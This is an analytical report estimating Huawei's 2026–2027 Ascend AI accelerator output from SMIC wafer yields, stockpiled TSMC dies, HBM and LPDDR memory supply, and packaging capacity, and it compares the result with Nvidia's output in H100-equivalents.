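The most widely quoted yield comes from the Financial Times. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), published in February, cites the newspaper's figure of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier. Huawei's target was 60%, and the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. Three months earlier, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) had cited a figure of about 20% for the 910C.

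Later figures are no better. In December 2025, TrendForce estimated yields of around 20% for N+3 and N+4. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives 20% for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 accelerators. Wccftech discusses a rumour that SMIC's "5nm" process yields 60% to 70%, but doubts it and cites another leaker who says the source made it up.

A yield figure is hard to use without the die size. The last column of the table gives the defect density implied by each yield under the Poisson model, where it can be calculated.

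| Period | Reported yield | What it covers | Origin | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 20% | Huawei's latest AI chips | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 0.24 for a 665 mm² die |
| November 2024 | About 20% | Ascend 910C | Press reports, via TrendForce | 0.24 |
| February 2025 | Nearly 40% | Huawei's latest AI chips | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 0.14 for a 665 mm² die |
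| Target set by early 2025 | 60% | Huawei's latest AI chips | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 0.08 for a 665 mm² die |
| Late 2025 | 20% | Siyuan 590 and 690 | TechRadar | Unknown die size |
| December 2025 | About 20% | N+3 and N+4 | TrendForce's estimate | 0.40 for a 400 mm² die; 1.15 for a 140 mm² die |

Epoch AI's illustrative defect density of 0.26 is close to the Financial Times' figure for early 2024, and half that density is close to the newspaper's figure for February 2025. If the newspaper is right about the improvement, the middle row of the earlier table may be too pessimistic for N+2. At a 40% yield, each wafer would supply 32 good 910C dies, and 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.9 million accelerators a year.

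But the 40% figure may not measure SMIC's process at all. TechInsights later found TSMC-made dies in a 910C, so a yield for Huawei's finished chips could cover dies from both foundries. It could also include packaging losses. If one package in five failed, a 40% final yield would mean a 50% die yield.

TrendForce's estimate of a 20% yield for N+3 has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't specify a die size. A 20% yield on a 400 mm² die leaves about 29 good dies per wafer. On a phone-sized die of 140 mm², the same yield implies a defect density so high that only 1% of the 950's dies would work, or between one and two per wafer. TrendForce also gives 20% for N+4, which no teardown has found in a product, so at least that figure is unlikely to describe volume production.

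The Cambricon figure combines a chip in production with one that was still being tested. TrendForce reports that the 590 entered volume production on N+2 in the third quarter of 2024, but that mass production of the 690 might not begin until the second half of 2026. Low yields are normal for early test wafers and are a poor predictor of later output.

Yields should improve as SMIC gains experience, and SemiAnalysis considers its own yield assumptions conservative for that reason. But according to TrendForce, SMIC is replacing imported tools and parts with Chinese ones, which is making its production lines less stable. An estimate for late 2026 therefore should not just extend the rise in yield from 20% to 40%.

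### Whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips

TechInsights forecast in March 2026 that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account of one such chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI states that SMIC makes the 950's compute dies on N+3, and that one version of the chip, the 950PR, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026.

No laboratory has published a teardown of the 950 that would settle the question. TechInsights (2025) announced that it had analysed a 910C, and it had examined the 910B the year before. Epoch AI refers to a "purported image" of the 950PR that shows two compute dies in the centre and what appear to be input/output dies beside them. An image of the package can show how many dies it contains, but not whether they were made on N+2 or N+3. The calculations here leave out the input/output dies, which would need their own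 wafers, possibly on an older process.

Both accounts could be partly right because TechInsights was writing about dies "much larger" than a phone chip's. At 0.52 defects per cm², an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a scanner can expose, yields less than 2%, or about one good die per wafer. A 400 mm² die yields 12%, which is poor but still gives 18 good dies per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) similarly argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields, large volumes and a commercially viable product.

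Whether a yield is "viable" also depends on the standard used. In March, TechInsights expected that China might keep developing N+3 out of national pride even if it failed commercially. A foundry with state support and customers who can't easily buy from Nvidia can accept a yield that would ruin an ordinary supplier. But a low yield still means fewer working dies per wafer, so output estimates have to account for it even when the foundry is subsidized.

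Epoch AI's production estimate gives a rough check on how low N+3's yield could be. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s of all versions in 2026, which would take 2.14 million good dies. SMIC would need to start only about 3,500 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer, or about 10,000 at 18 per wafer. If TrendForce's 20% yield were for phone-sized dies, SMIC would need about 124,000 wafers a month, twice its forecast advanced capacity. The 20% must therefore be for larger dies or be too low, unless Huawei is making far fewer 950s or using N+2 for them.

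The choice of process affects estimates of 950 output less than the dispute suggests. A 400 mm² die takes up the same area on either process, so N+3 changes the number of good dies per wafer only through its defect density. Until someone cuts open a 950, it is reasonable to assume 18 to 50 good dies per wafer. The upper end requires N+3's defect density to be as low as Epoch AI assumes N+2's is.

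### Who gets the wafers

SMIC can't use all of its advanced wafers for Ascend. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that a relatively small share of its capacity went to Ascend dies, because small phone processors made more business sense while yields were poor. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, one wafer yields either about 320 working Kirin 9020 phone processors or enough logic dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs.

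Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needed 30 million Kirin processors of that size in a year, it would use about 93,000 wafers, or 7,800 a month. Making half as many would free enough wafers for the logic in about 1.2 million 950s. The trade-off is steeper for a stacked phone chip such as the Kirin 9050 Pro, which needs two dies.

SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei could make this switch because other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, could have TSMC make their own processors, so SMIC did not have to supply the whole country. SemiAnalysis also believed that Huawei was getting data-centre CPUs and network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI.

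The US rule of November 2026 weakens the first part of that argument. According to 经济观察报, a Chinese company can still ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a new chip, and a foreign foundry can make the chip if the bureau finds that it isn't controlled. Phone processors that don't get this clearance could take up more of SMIC's advanced wafers just as Huawei wants more of them for Ascend.

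Other AI chip designers also compete for these lines, mostly for N+2, which has the best yield and stability of China's advanced processes, according to TrendForce. The only published shares of SMIC's advanced capacity come from a July 2026 contributor's column in 钛媒体, *华为43%，寒武11%*, which gives Huawei 43% and Cambricon 11% for 2026. It is unclear where these percentages come from or whether Huawei's share includes phone chips, so they are useful only for trying out scenarios.

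If SemiAnalysis's forecast is right and SMIC uses 95% of its capacity, SMIC would start 600,000 advanced wafers in 2026. Huawei's 43% share would be 258,000 wafers. Making 30 million phones would take 93,000 of those, leaving 165,000 for Ascend. At 50 good dies per wafer, that would provide enough logic for about 4.2 million Ascend 950s. At 18 good dies per wafer, it would be enough for 1.5 million.

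In the low case, SMIC starts only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, and Huawei gets 103,000 in the year. Making processors for the same 30 million phones would leave about 10,000 wafers, enough for 250,000 Ascend 950s. To supply the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects, Huawei would have to cut its phone processors to about 20 million, even with 50 good dies per wafer. In this case, a small error in estimated phone sales or total capacity therefore has a large effect on the estimate of Ascend output.

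Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon wanted to more than triple its output, including up to 300,000 of its 590 and 690 chips. TrendForce doubted that SMIC had enough capacity for that increase.

The die sizes of Cambricon's chips are not public. If each accelerator needs one die as large as the 910C's and 20% of the dies work, SMIC would get 16 good dies per wafer and Cambricon would need about 2,600 wafers a month, or 5,200 if each accelerator had two dies. An 11% share of 60,000 wafers is 6,600, enough for either design, but 11% of 20,000 is 2,200, too few even with one die per accelerator. TrendForce's doubts are therefore much better founded if SMIC's capacity is near the low case.

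### Can 20,000 wafers make millions of dies a month?

In the same article, SemiAnalysis writes that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies per month. For the large die used in the 910B and 910C, the formula rules this out. A wafer holds about 80 of them, so 20,000 wafers contain

20,000 × 80 = 1.6 million candidates.

That is the number SMIC would get if every die worked. At 18% yield, it would get about 280,000 good dies a month, and at 40% it would get 640,000.

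"Per month" was probably meant to be "per year". Over a year, the same wafers would supply 3.4 million good dies at 18% and 7.7 million at 40%. Other numbers in the article also fit an annual figure. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. It also wrote that using all of SMIC's advanced capacity for Ascend could produce tens of millions of dies a year.

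Huawei's own plans were smaller still. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for all of 2026, which happens to equal the number of candidate dies on a single month's 20,000 wafers.

More of the 950's smaller dies fit on each wafer, but not enough to support the monthly claim. At that size, 20,000 wafers hold 2.9 million candidate dies, of which about 1 million work at a 35% yield.

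SemiAnalysis's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. SMIC can supply a substantial number of Ascend dies with a modest share of its advanced lines, provided that those lines are as large as SemiAnalysis estimates. To make 1 million good 910C-sized dies in a year at 40% yield, SMIC would need about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6% of the monthly capacity of 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025. At 18% yield, it would need about 5,900 a month, or 13%.

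### The dies TSMC made

SemiAnalysis reports that the TSMC dies in earlier Ascend chips came from a stock of more than 2.9 million, which Huawei obtained in violation of US export controls. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Epoch AI traces about $500 million of 7nm wafer purchases in 2024 to Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company for Huawei.

In October 2025, Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* cited a TechInsights teardown that found TSMC dies in Huawei's 910C accelerator. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling these chips. Earlier press reports had described the 910C as a wholly domestic chip made by SMIC on N+2. This is false for the unit TechInsights opened, but other 910Cs may contain SMIC dies.

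This supply was large relative to SMIC's output. At 14 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 205,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which is ten months of production at 20,000 wafers a month. Even at 40% yield, it would need 91,000 wafers.

It may also have been large enough to cover everything Huawei shipped for two years. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Treating all of the 2024 units as 910Bs gives

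507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1.97 million dies.

If every package had worked, TSMC's dies could have supplied all of these accelerators, with about 930,000 dies left over. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for this period, Huawei would have needed 2.46 million dies and had 440,000 left.

SMIC made Ascend dies in those years, and some of them could have gone into products, but shipments alone don't show that any did. An analyst who credited SMIC with every accelerator shipped in 2025 would attribute almost 1.5 million good dies to it, when SMIC could have made anywhere from none to nearly all of the dies in those products. If Huawei used more of SMIC's dies, it would have kept more of TSMC's for later.

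The correction still matters for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected in September 2025 that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts during the year. Making all 1.6 million dies in Huawei's reported plan would take SMIC about 9,400 wafers a month, assuming that every die is the larger size and each wafer yields 14 good dies. Subtracting the 440,000 to 930,000 leftover TSMC dies lowers this to between 3,900 and 6,800.

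The same subtraction applies to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. About 430,000 of them are 910Cs, which contain 860,000 dies in total, and the leftover TSMC stock could supply between half and all of those dies. The other 1.07 million are 950s, which cannot use the old dies and need logic from new wafers. The number of 950s is therefore a much better guide than the number of 910Cs to what SMIC can produce.

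## Checking whether memory and packaging can keep pace

Huawei can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, whether that is logic dies, memory or packaging capacity. Analysts have to compare the three separately for each Ascend chip, because memory made for one may not fit another.

### From memory wafers to usable stacks

HBM consists of DRAM, the working memory found in ordinary computers. Each new generation (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4) moves more data per second. A memory maker and its packaging partners turn DRAM wafers into stacks in roughly this order:

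1. They etch deep vertical holes into the silicon and fill them with copper, which will carry signals and power between the layers.
2. They test the dies and grind the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres.
3. They cut the wafer up, stack eight or twelve good dies on a base die, and join the layers with tiny solder bumps.
4. They test the finished stack.

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), loses most of its HBM dies in testing and assembly. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of its HBM3 dies pass the wafer test and that 70% of the eight-layer stacks then survive assembly. On those assumptions, about 25% of the dies end up in working stacks (0.35 × 0.70). HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary DRAM dies because they are larger and have to perform better. During stacking, they can crack, warp or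 bond badly.

Taller memory stacks are more likely to fail. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive and every layer carries the same risk, each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

The number of stacks per wafer also depends on the size of the memory die. If the die is 120 mm², the formula used for logic dies gives 528 dies per wafer, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks at 100% yield. At CXMT's estimated yields, about 16 of those stacks would work. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts the yield of SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, at 70%, which would give it about 46 working stacks from the same wafer.

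### The foreign stockpile

Until recently, Huawei's accelerators relied on imported memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates.

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that the controls covered memory more advanced than HBM2E. In a later SemiAnalysis article, Wang and colleagues wrote that the controls also cover HBM2E. The later account fits the buying rush better, because Epoch AI describes the stockpiled Samsung memory as largely HBM2E, and Chinese firms would have had little reason to hoard it if they could have kept buying it legally.

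A 910C needs eight of these 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million accelerators. That figure, from SemiAnalysis, assumes that Huawei gets every stack and that no package fails. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages worked. Its estimate of what was left at the start of 2026 runs as follows:

- Huawei received 10.4 million stacks.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. These contain 6.1 million stacks.
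- Allowing for failed packages, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make them.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 work.

The result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei received 70%, it would have had only 1.5 million left, enough for 150,000 working 910Cs.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to the 280,000 because it thinks memory smuggled in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused. It estimates the smuggling from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM into China. Epoch treats revenue above each company's usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at $15 each and assumes 80% went to Huawei. It calls the estimate highly speculative.

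The assumed price may be too low. Sources told Reuters that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and the estimate would fall from 150,000 to 50,000.

Smuggling through other companies would push the estimate the other way. SemiAnalysis reported that CoAsia and Faraday supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, but by September 2025 it believed this trade had stopped. Wang and colleagues describe other routes that were still open in June 2026. Chinese companies can buy HBM through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished AI chips, and the buyer then removes the memory and repackages it with a Chinese processor. None of this would appear in the two distributors' accounts unless those distributors were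 involved.

### CXMT's ramp

Wang and colleagues estimate how much of CXMT's wafer capacity goes to HBM. The last column of the table shows each year-end rate multiplied by the yield of 16 stacks per wafer.

| End of year | CXMT's total DRAM capacity (wpm) | HBM capacity (wpm) | HBM share | Eight-layer stacks a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 1.0 million |
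| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 5.8 million |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 10.6 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 19.2 million |

Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 60,000 wafers a month for CXMT's shift to HBM3, with mass production planned for the end of 2026. The lower estimate is better supported. Wang and colleagues checked it against CXMT's filings, in which ordinary DRAM accounts for about 99% of 2025 revenue. The prospectus for CXMT's share offering doesn't mention HBM, and none of the projects the offering would fund are for HBM.

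CXMT has commercial reasons to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage lifted its operating margin to about 70% in early 2026. The forecast therefore assumes that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would.

The year-end rates overstate annual output, as SMIC's do, and the delay is longer. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator, so accelerators completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If HBM capacity rose steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to 5,000 wpm at its end, and then to 30,000 wpm by the end of 2026, CXMT would start about 106,000 HBM wafers in that period. Multiplying the end-of-2026 monthly rate by twelve would give 360,000.

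At 16 stacks per wafer, those wafers yield 1.7 million stacks. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of them, plus everything from XMC, a smaller producer that it models at a tenth of CXMT's output. Huawei would then have about 1.44 million stacks. The 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so at an 80% packaging yield Huawei could make about 290,000 of these chips. Epoch's own estimate is 240,000. The two estimates are close, but both depend on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so they are not independent evidence.

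XMC is the least certain part of the domestic supply. Its owner, YMTC, makes flash memory and is moving into DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that YMTC expects to use about half of a planned factory for DRAM. Citrini Research believes the government is pushing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. Neither report gives an HBM output figure for XMC.

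### The start of HBM3E production

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters added on 28 October 2026 that the company had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, so the earlier output was probably samples.

Two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable. This is about the yield Wang and colleagues assumed for the older HBM3, although they expected taller HBM3E stacks to have lower yields. Reuters doesn't say how many layers CXMT's stacks have or whether the yield includes assembly. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

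With a five-month delay, wafers started in November or December won't become finished accelerators until spring 2027, so HBM3E production will add almost nothing to the 2026 total. The move to HBM3E may even mean that Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is too high. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip HBM3 altogether. If it did, Huawei would have little domestic memory for the 950DTs that Epoch expects it to make with such memory this year.

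### The 2026 mix

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, divided by the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Units | Memory | Origin of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | Probably CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB of HBM | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB of HBM | CXMT and XMC |
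| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB of HBM | Smuggled in 2026 |

Half of these accelerators have no HBM, and only 16% use HBM made in China. The 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks, so it can't use the stockpile of older, slower 16 GB ones. Huawei could therefore run out of memory for one chip while it still has stacks for the other.

Some of the four rows are less reliable than others. The 750,000 950PRs come from a Huawei plan reported by Tom's Hardware, so that row doesn't measure memory supply or actual production. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but the match is weaker evidence because half of Epoch's total also comes from a reported company plan. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, so a short delay could move much of its output into 2027. Without the 240,000 units that need domestic HBM, the total would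 be 1.26 million.

### What Huawei gives up by using LPDDR

No teardown has identified the 950PR's memory. Epoch AI infers that it is similar to LPDDR because the chip's bandwidth is low and an image shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT could also have designed a custom product for Huawei.

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute die, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) and the 950DT has 4 TB/s. How much this matters depends on which stage of running a language model the chip handles. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it reads from memory for many tokens (words or parts of words). During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights again, along with a growing cache of earlier results.

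As a simplified example, suppose a model has 80 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, or 40 GB in total, and needs two operations per parameter for each token. Each chip can perform at most 2 quadrillion such operations a second.

- **Prefill:** A 1,000-token prompt takes 160 trillion operations, or 80 milliseconds. The 950PR needs 25 milliseconds to read the weights and the 950DT needs 10. Both can read while they calculate, so both finish in about 80 milliseconds.
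- **Decode:** One token takes only 0.08 milliseconds of calculation, but the chip must still read all 40 GB. The 950PR can produce at most 40 tokens a second for one user, and the 950DT 100.

An operator can serve many users together and share each reading of the weights among them, which narrows the gap. But the chip also has to read a separate cache for each user.

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that LPDDR was unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models or for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text as it trains. The objection is sound for decode but much weaker for prefill, where the 950PR loses little, and operators can run the two stages on different chips. Nvidia sells a product with similar specifications to the 950PR, the RTX Pro 6000. A data centre would still need other chips for decode, and even the older 910C has twice the 950PR's bandwidth.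 So 750,000 950PRs are not a full substitute for the same number of 950DTs.

LPDDR itself is unlikely to limit production. If 80% of packages work, making 750,000 950PRs takes 120 million gigabytes of memory. If an LPDDR wafer yields three times the 384 GB that CXMT gets from an HBM wafer in the earlier example, this would take about 8,700 wafers a month, or roughly 3% of CXMT's capacity. CXMT is also improving its LPDDR. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company's fifth-generation DRAM process entered mass production in September and that it introduced two higher-capacity LPDDR5X chips. Huawei would have to compete with phone and computer makers for this memory, but it could solve that problem with money more easily than it could solve a shortage of HBM.

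### Packaging capacity and yield

SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging company, founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014, and it is now one of the country's main packagers of AI chips. According to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026), SMIC sold its stake in 2021 for about $400 million, a move widely seen as an attempt to protect SJ Semiconductor from US restrictions. SMIC and SJ Semiconductor still work closely together. Multi-chip packaging grew from 5.3% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025.

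Local officials plan for SJ Semiconductor's projects to provide 16,000 wafers a month of three-dimensional multi-chip packaging at full production, according to a June 2025 note by Kaiyuan Securities analysts 陈蓉芳 and 陈瑜熙. Such capacity figures are rare. If each wafer held 27 packages of about 1,600 mm², roughly the size needed for a 950DT, the line could assemble 5.2 million a year. At 2,500 mm², closer to a 910C, it could assemble 2.7 million. Even at an 80% yield, both figures are well above Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends. But the capacity is only planned, other customers will use some of it, and the wafers may not correspond to AI packages in this way.

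Other companies have announced investments without a comparable capacity figure:

| Company | Project or role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | 10 billion yuan plant for 3D packaging in Shanghai; construction began by July 2026 | Li (2026), in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* |
| JCET | 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for AI chips, high-density memory and car electronics | Li (2026), in *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* |
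| Tongfu | Works with CXMT on assembling HBM | Wang and colleagues |

The new plants will come too late for 2026. Their budgets are also a poor guide to accelerator output, since JCET's plant will serve several markets and Tongfu's work with CXMT produces memory stacks rather than finished accelerators.

Export controls restrict packaging less than they restrict lithography. SemiAnalysis notes that the US controls the most advanced machines for bonding HBM3 layers, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Japanese suppliers can still sell the equipment for making the vertical connections. Packagers other than CXMT can also do some of this work, so controls on CXMT alone would not stop all of it.

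Packaging yield matters even when the packaging lines have spare capacity, because each failed package can waste good logic dies and scarce memory. At an 80% yield, Huawei has to start 1.875 million packages to finish 1.5 million. Raising the yield to 90% would give it 12.5% more accelerators from the same parts. For the versions that use HBM, that would help as much as a 12.5% increase in the supply of HBM stacks.

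### Whether memory or SMIC is the tighter limit

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both say HBM is Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that SMIC could supply many more Ascend dies than Huawei could get memory for. It also pointed to trade talks in which Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. In October 2026, Reuters' sources also said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output.

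Epoch calculates its production estimate by assuming that HBM is the limit, so the estimate shouldn't count as further evidence for this view. Epoch acknowledges that its forecasts for domestic output are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, seems to disagree. In its July 2026 commentary, Liang and Li call SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than design capability. But they are comparing manufacturing with design, so a memory shortage could still be worse than the wafer shortage. Two weeks earlier, in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, Li (2026) had described the bottleneck as shifting to packaging and testing. New investment in packaging is consistent with that view, but it could equally prevent a shortage.

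Both constraints can be real for different companies. Huawei has first claim on SMIC's advanced lines, and Epoch assumes that it also takes most of CXMT's HBM. Smaller designers have lower priority for both. In the earlier calculation, CXMT's other customers would share about 420,000 stacks in 2026. If each accelerator used four stacks and 80% of packages worked, they could make 85,000 units. Cambricon alone reportedly wanted to make up to 300,000 of its two leading chips. It may have foreign memory in stock, but to reach that number it would need far more memory than its share of CXMT's output.

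Recent prices and sales don't show whether the logic or memory shortage hurts the smaller companies more. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their plans to expand production. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations because of tighter chip supply, which could mean logic, memory or both. SMIC's wafer supply is more likely than memory to limit a designer whose chips use LPDDR or one that has just lost access to TSMC.

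### Doubling SMIC's output, or freeing the memory

Whether memory and packaging can keep pace with Huawei's chip production depends on how many advanced wafers SMIC actually makes. The table below uses the earlier wafer scenarios, in which Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's advanced wafers and first makes 30 million phone processors. The remaining wafers go to Ascend 950s, with 18 or 50 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield. The table also assumes enough memory for 1.07 million 950s, as in Epoch AI's mix, and no limit on packaging capacity.

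| SMIC's advanced wafers | Good dies per wafer | 950s a year | If SMIC's output doubles and memory stays fixed | If memory is unlimited and SMIC's output stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 a year | 50 | 1.07 million | 1.07 million | 3.3 million |
| 600,000 a year | 18 | 1.07 million | 1.07 million | 1.19 million |
| 240,000 a year | 50 | 0.20 million | 1.07 million | 0.20 million |
| 240,000 a year | 18 | 0.07 million | 0.82 million | 0.07 million |

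The first two rows use SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast. Memory limits production in both, so doubling SMIC's output would add no accelerators. Unlimited memory would triple production if yields are good, but add only 11% if they are poor, because Huawei would soon run out of logic dies.

In the last two rows, which use Nikkei Asia's lower figure, SMIC is the limit. Phone processors take up nearly all of Huawei's wafers, so doubling SMIC's output increases the number left for Ascend elevenfold. More memory would make no difference, though Huawei could free some wafers by making fewer phones.

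The second column of results treats the 750,000 950PRs as a fixed ceiling, but Huawei could buy more LPDDR. If SMIC doubled its output in the second row, Huawei would have enough logic for about 2.7 million 950PRs as well as its 320,000 950DTs. The LPDDR would take roughly 9% of CXMT's capacity. Packaging could then become a serious constraint, since Huawei would have to start 3.8 million packages. All of the extra accelerators would be 950PRs, which are suited to prefill, so more wafers from SMIC can raise the number of Ascends without adding the kind of capacity that decode needs most.

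SemiAnalysis estimated that unlimited memory would have a larger effect. In September 2025 it expected Huawei to make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with domestic HBM, and over 5 million with enough HBM for all the logic SMIC could supply. Five million 910Cs contain 10 million dies. At a 40% yield, or 32 good dies per wafer, they would take 313,000 wafers, about half of the 600,000 that SMIC would start in 2026 under SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast. At an 18% yield they would take 714,000, more than SMIC's entire advanced output. Huawei could therefore make 5 million only if SMIC's yields are well above the low end of the reported range and Huawei gets far more of SMIC's wafers than its current plans require.

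### How the limit could shift in 2027

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year, which would leave it with one fewer source of memory in 2027. Huawei would then have no equivalent to the 430,000 910Cs in the 2026 mix unless smuggling grows.

CXMT's ramp could more than make up for that. If its HBM capacity rises steadily to 55,000 wpm by the end of 2027, accelerators finished that year will draw on about 385,000 wafers, compared with 106,000 in 2026. With the same yields, and with Huawei's share falling to 70% as Epoch assumes, Huawei would have enough domestic HBM for about 1 million 96 GB accelerators, or fewer if newer models need more memory. Ma reports that Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027.

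If Huawei also repeated this year's plan for 750,000 950PRs, it would have memory for about 1.75 million accelerators. If SMIC reached the 80,000 wpm that SemiAnalysis forecasts by the end of 2027, and the share of wafers and number of phones stayed the same, it could supply logic for about 1.8 million accelerators at 18 good dies per wafer. The two supplies would be almost equal, so any further increase in memory would raise output only if SMIC also delivered more good dies.

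## Converting chip counts into computing power and comparing it with demand

A count of accelerators is a poor guide to how much computing power China gets from SMIC's wafers, because accelerators differ widely in speed. Nvidia's B300 can perform almost seven times as many four-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950.

### From accelerators to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts accelerators into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit throughput by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 is rated at 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch compares 16-bit ratings instead. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for a system of 384 910Cs, or 781 trillion per chip. An H100 is rated at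 989 trillion, so a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100.

Applying these ratios to the 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 gives

430,000 × 0.79 + 1,070,000 × 0.505 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents,

which matches Epoch's published total. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about 15% of the performance, and ends up with just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The most favourable end of Epoch's range is 6%.

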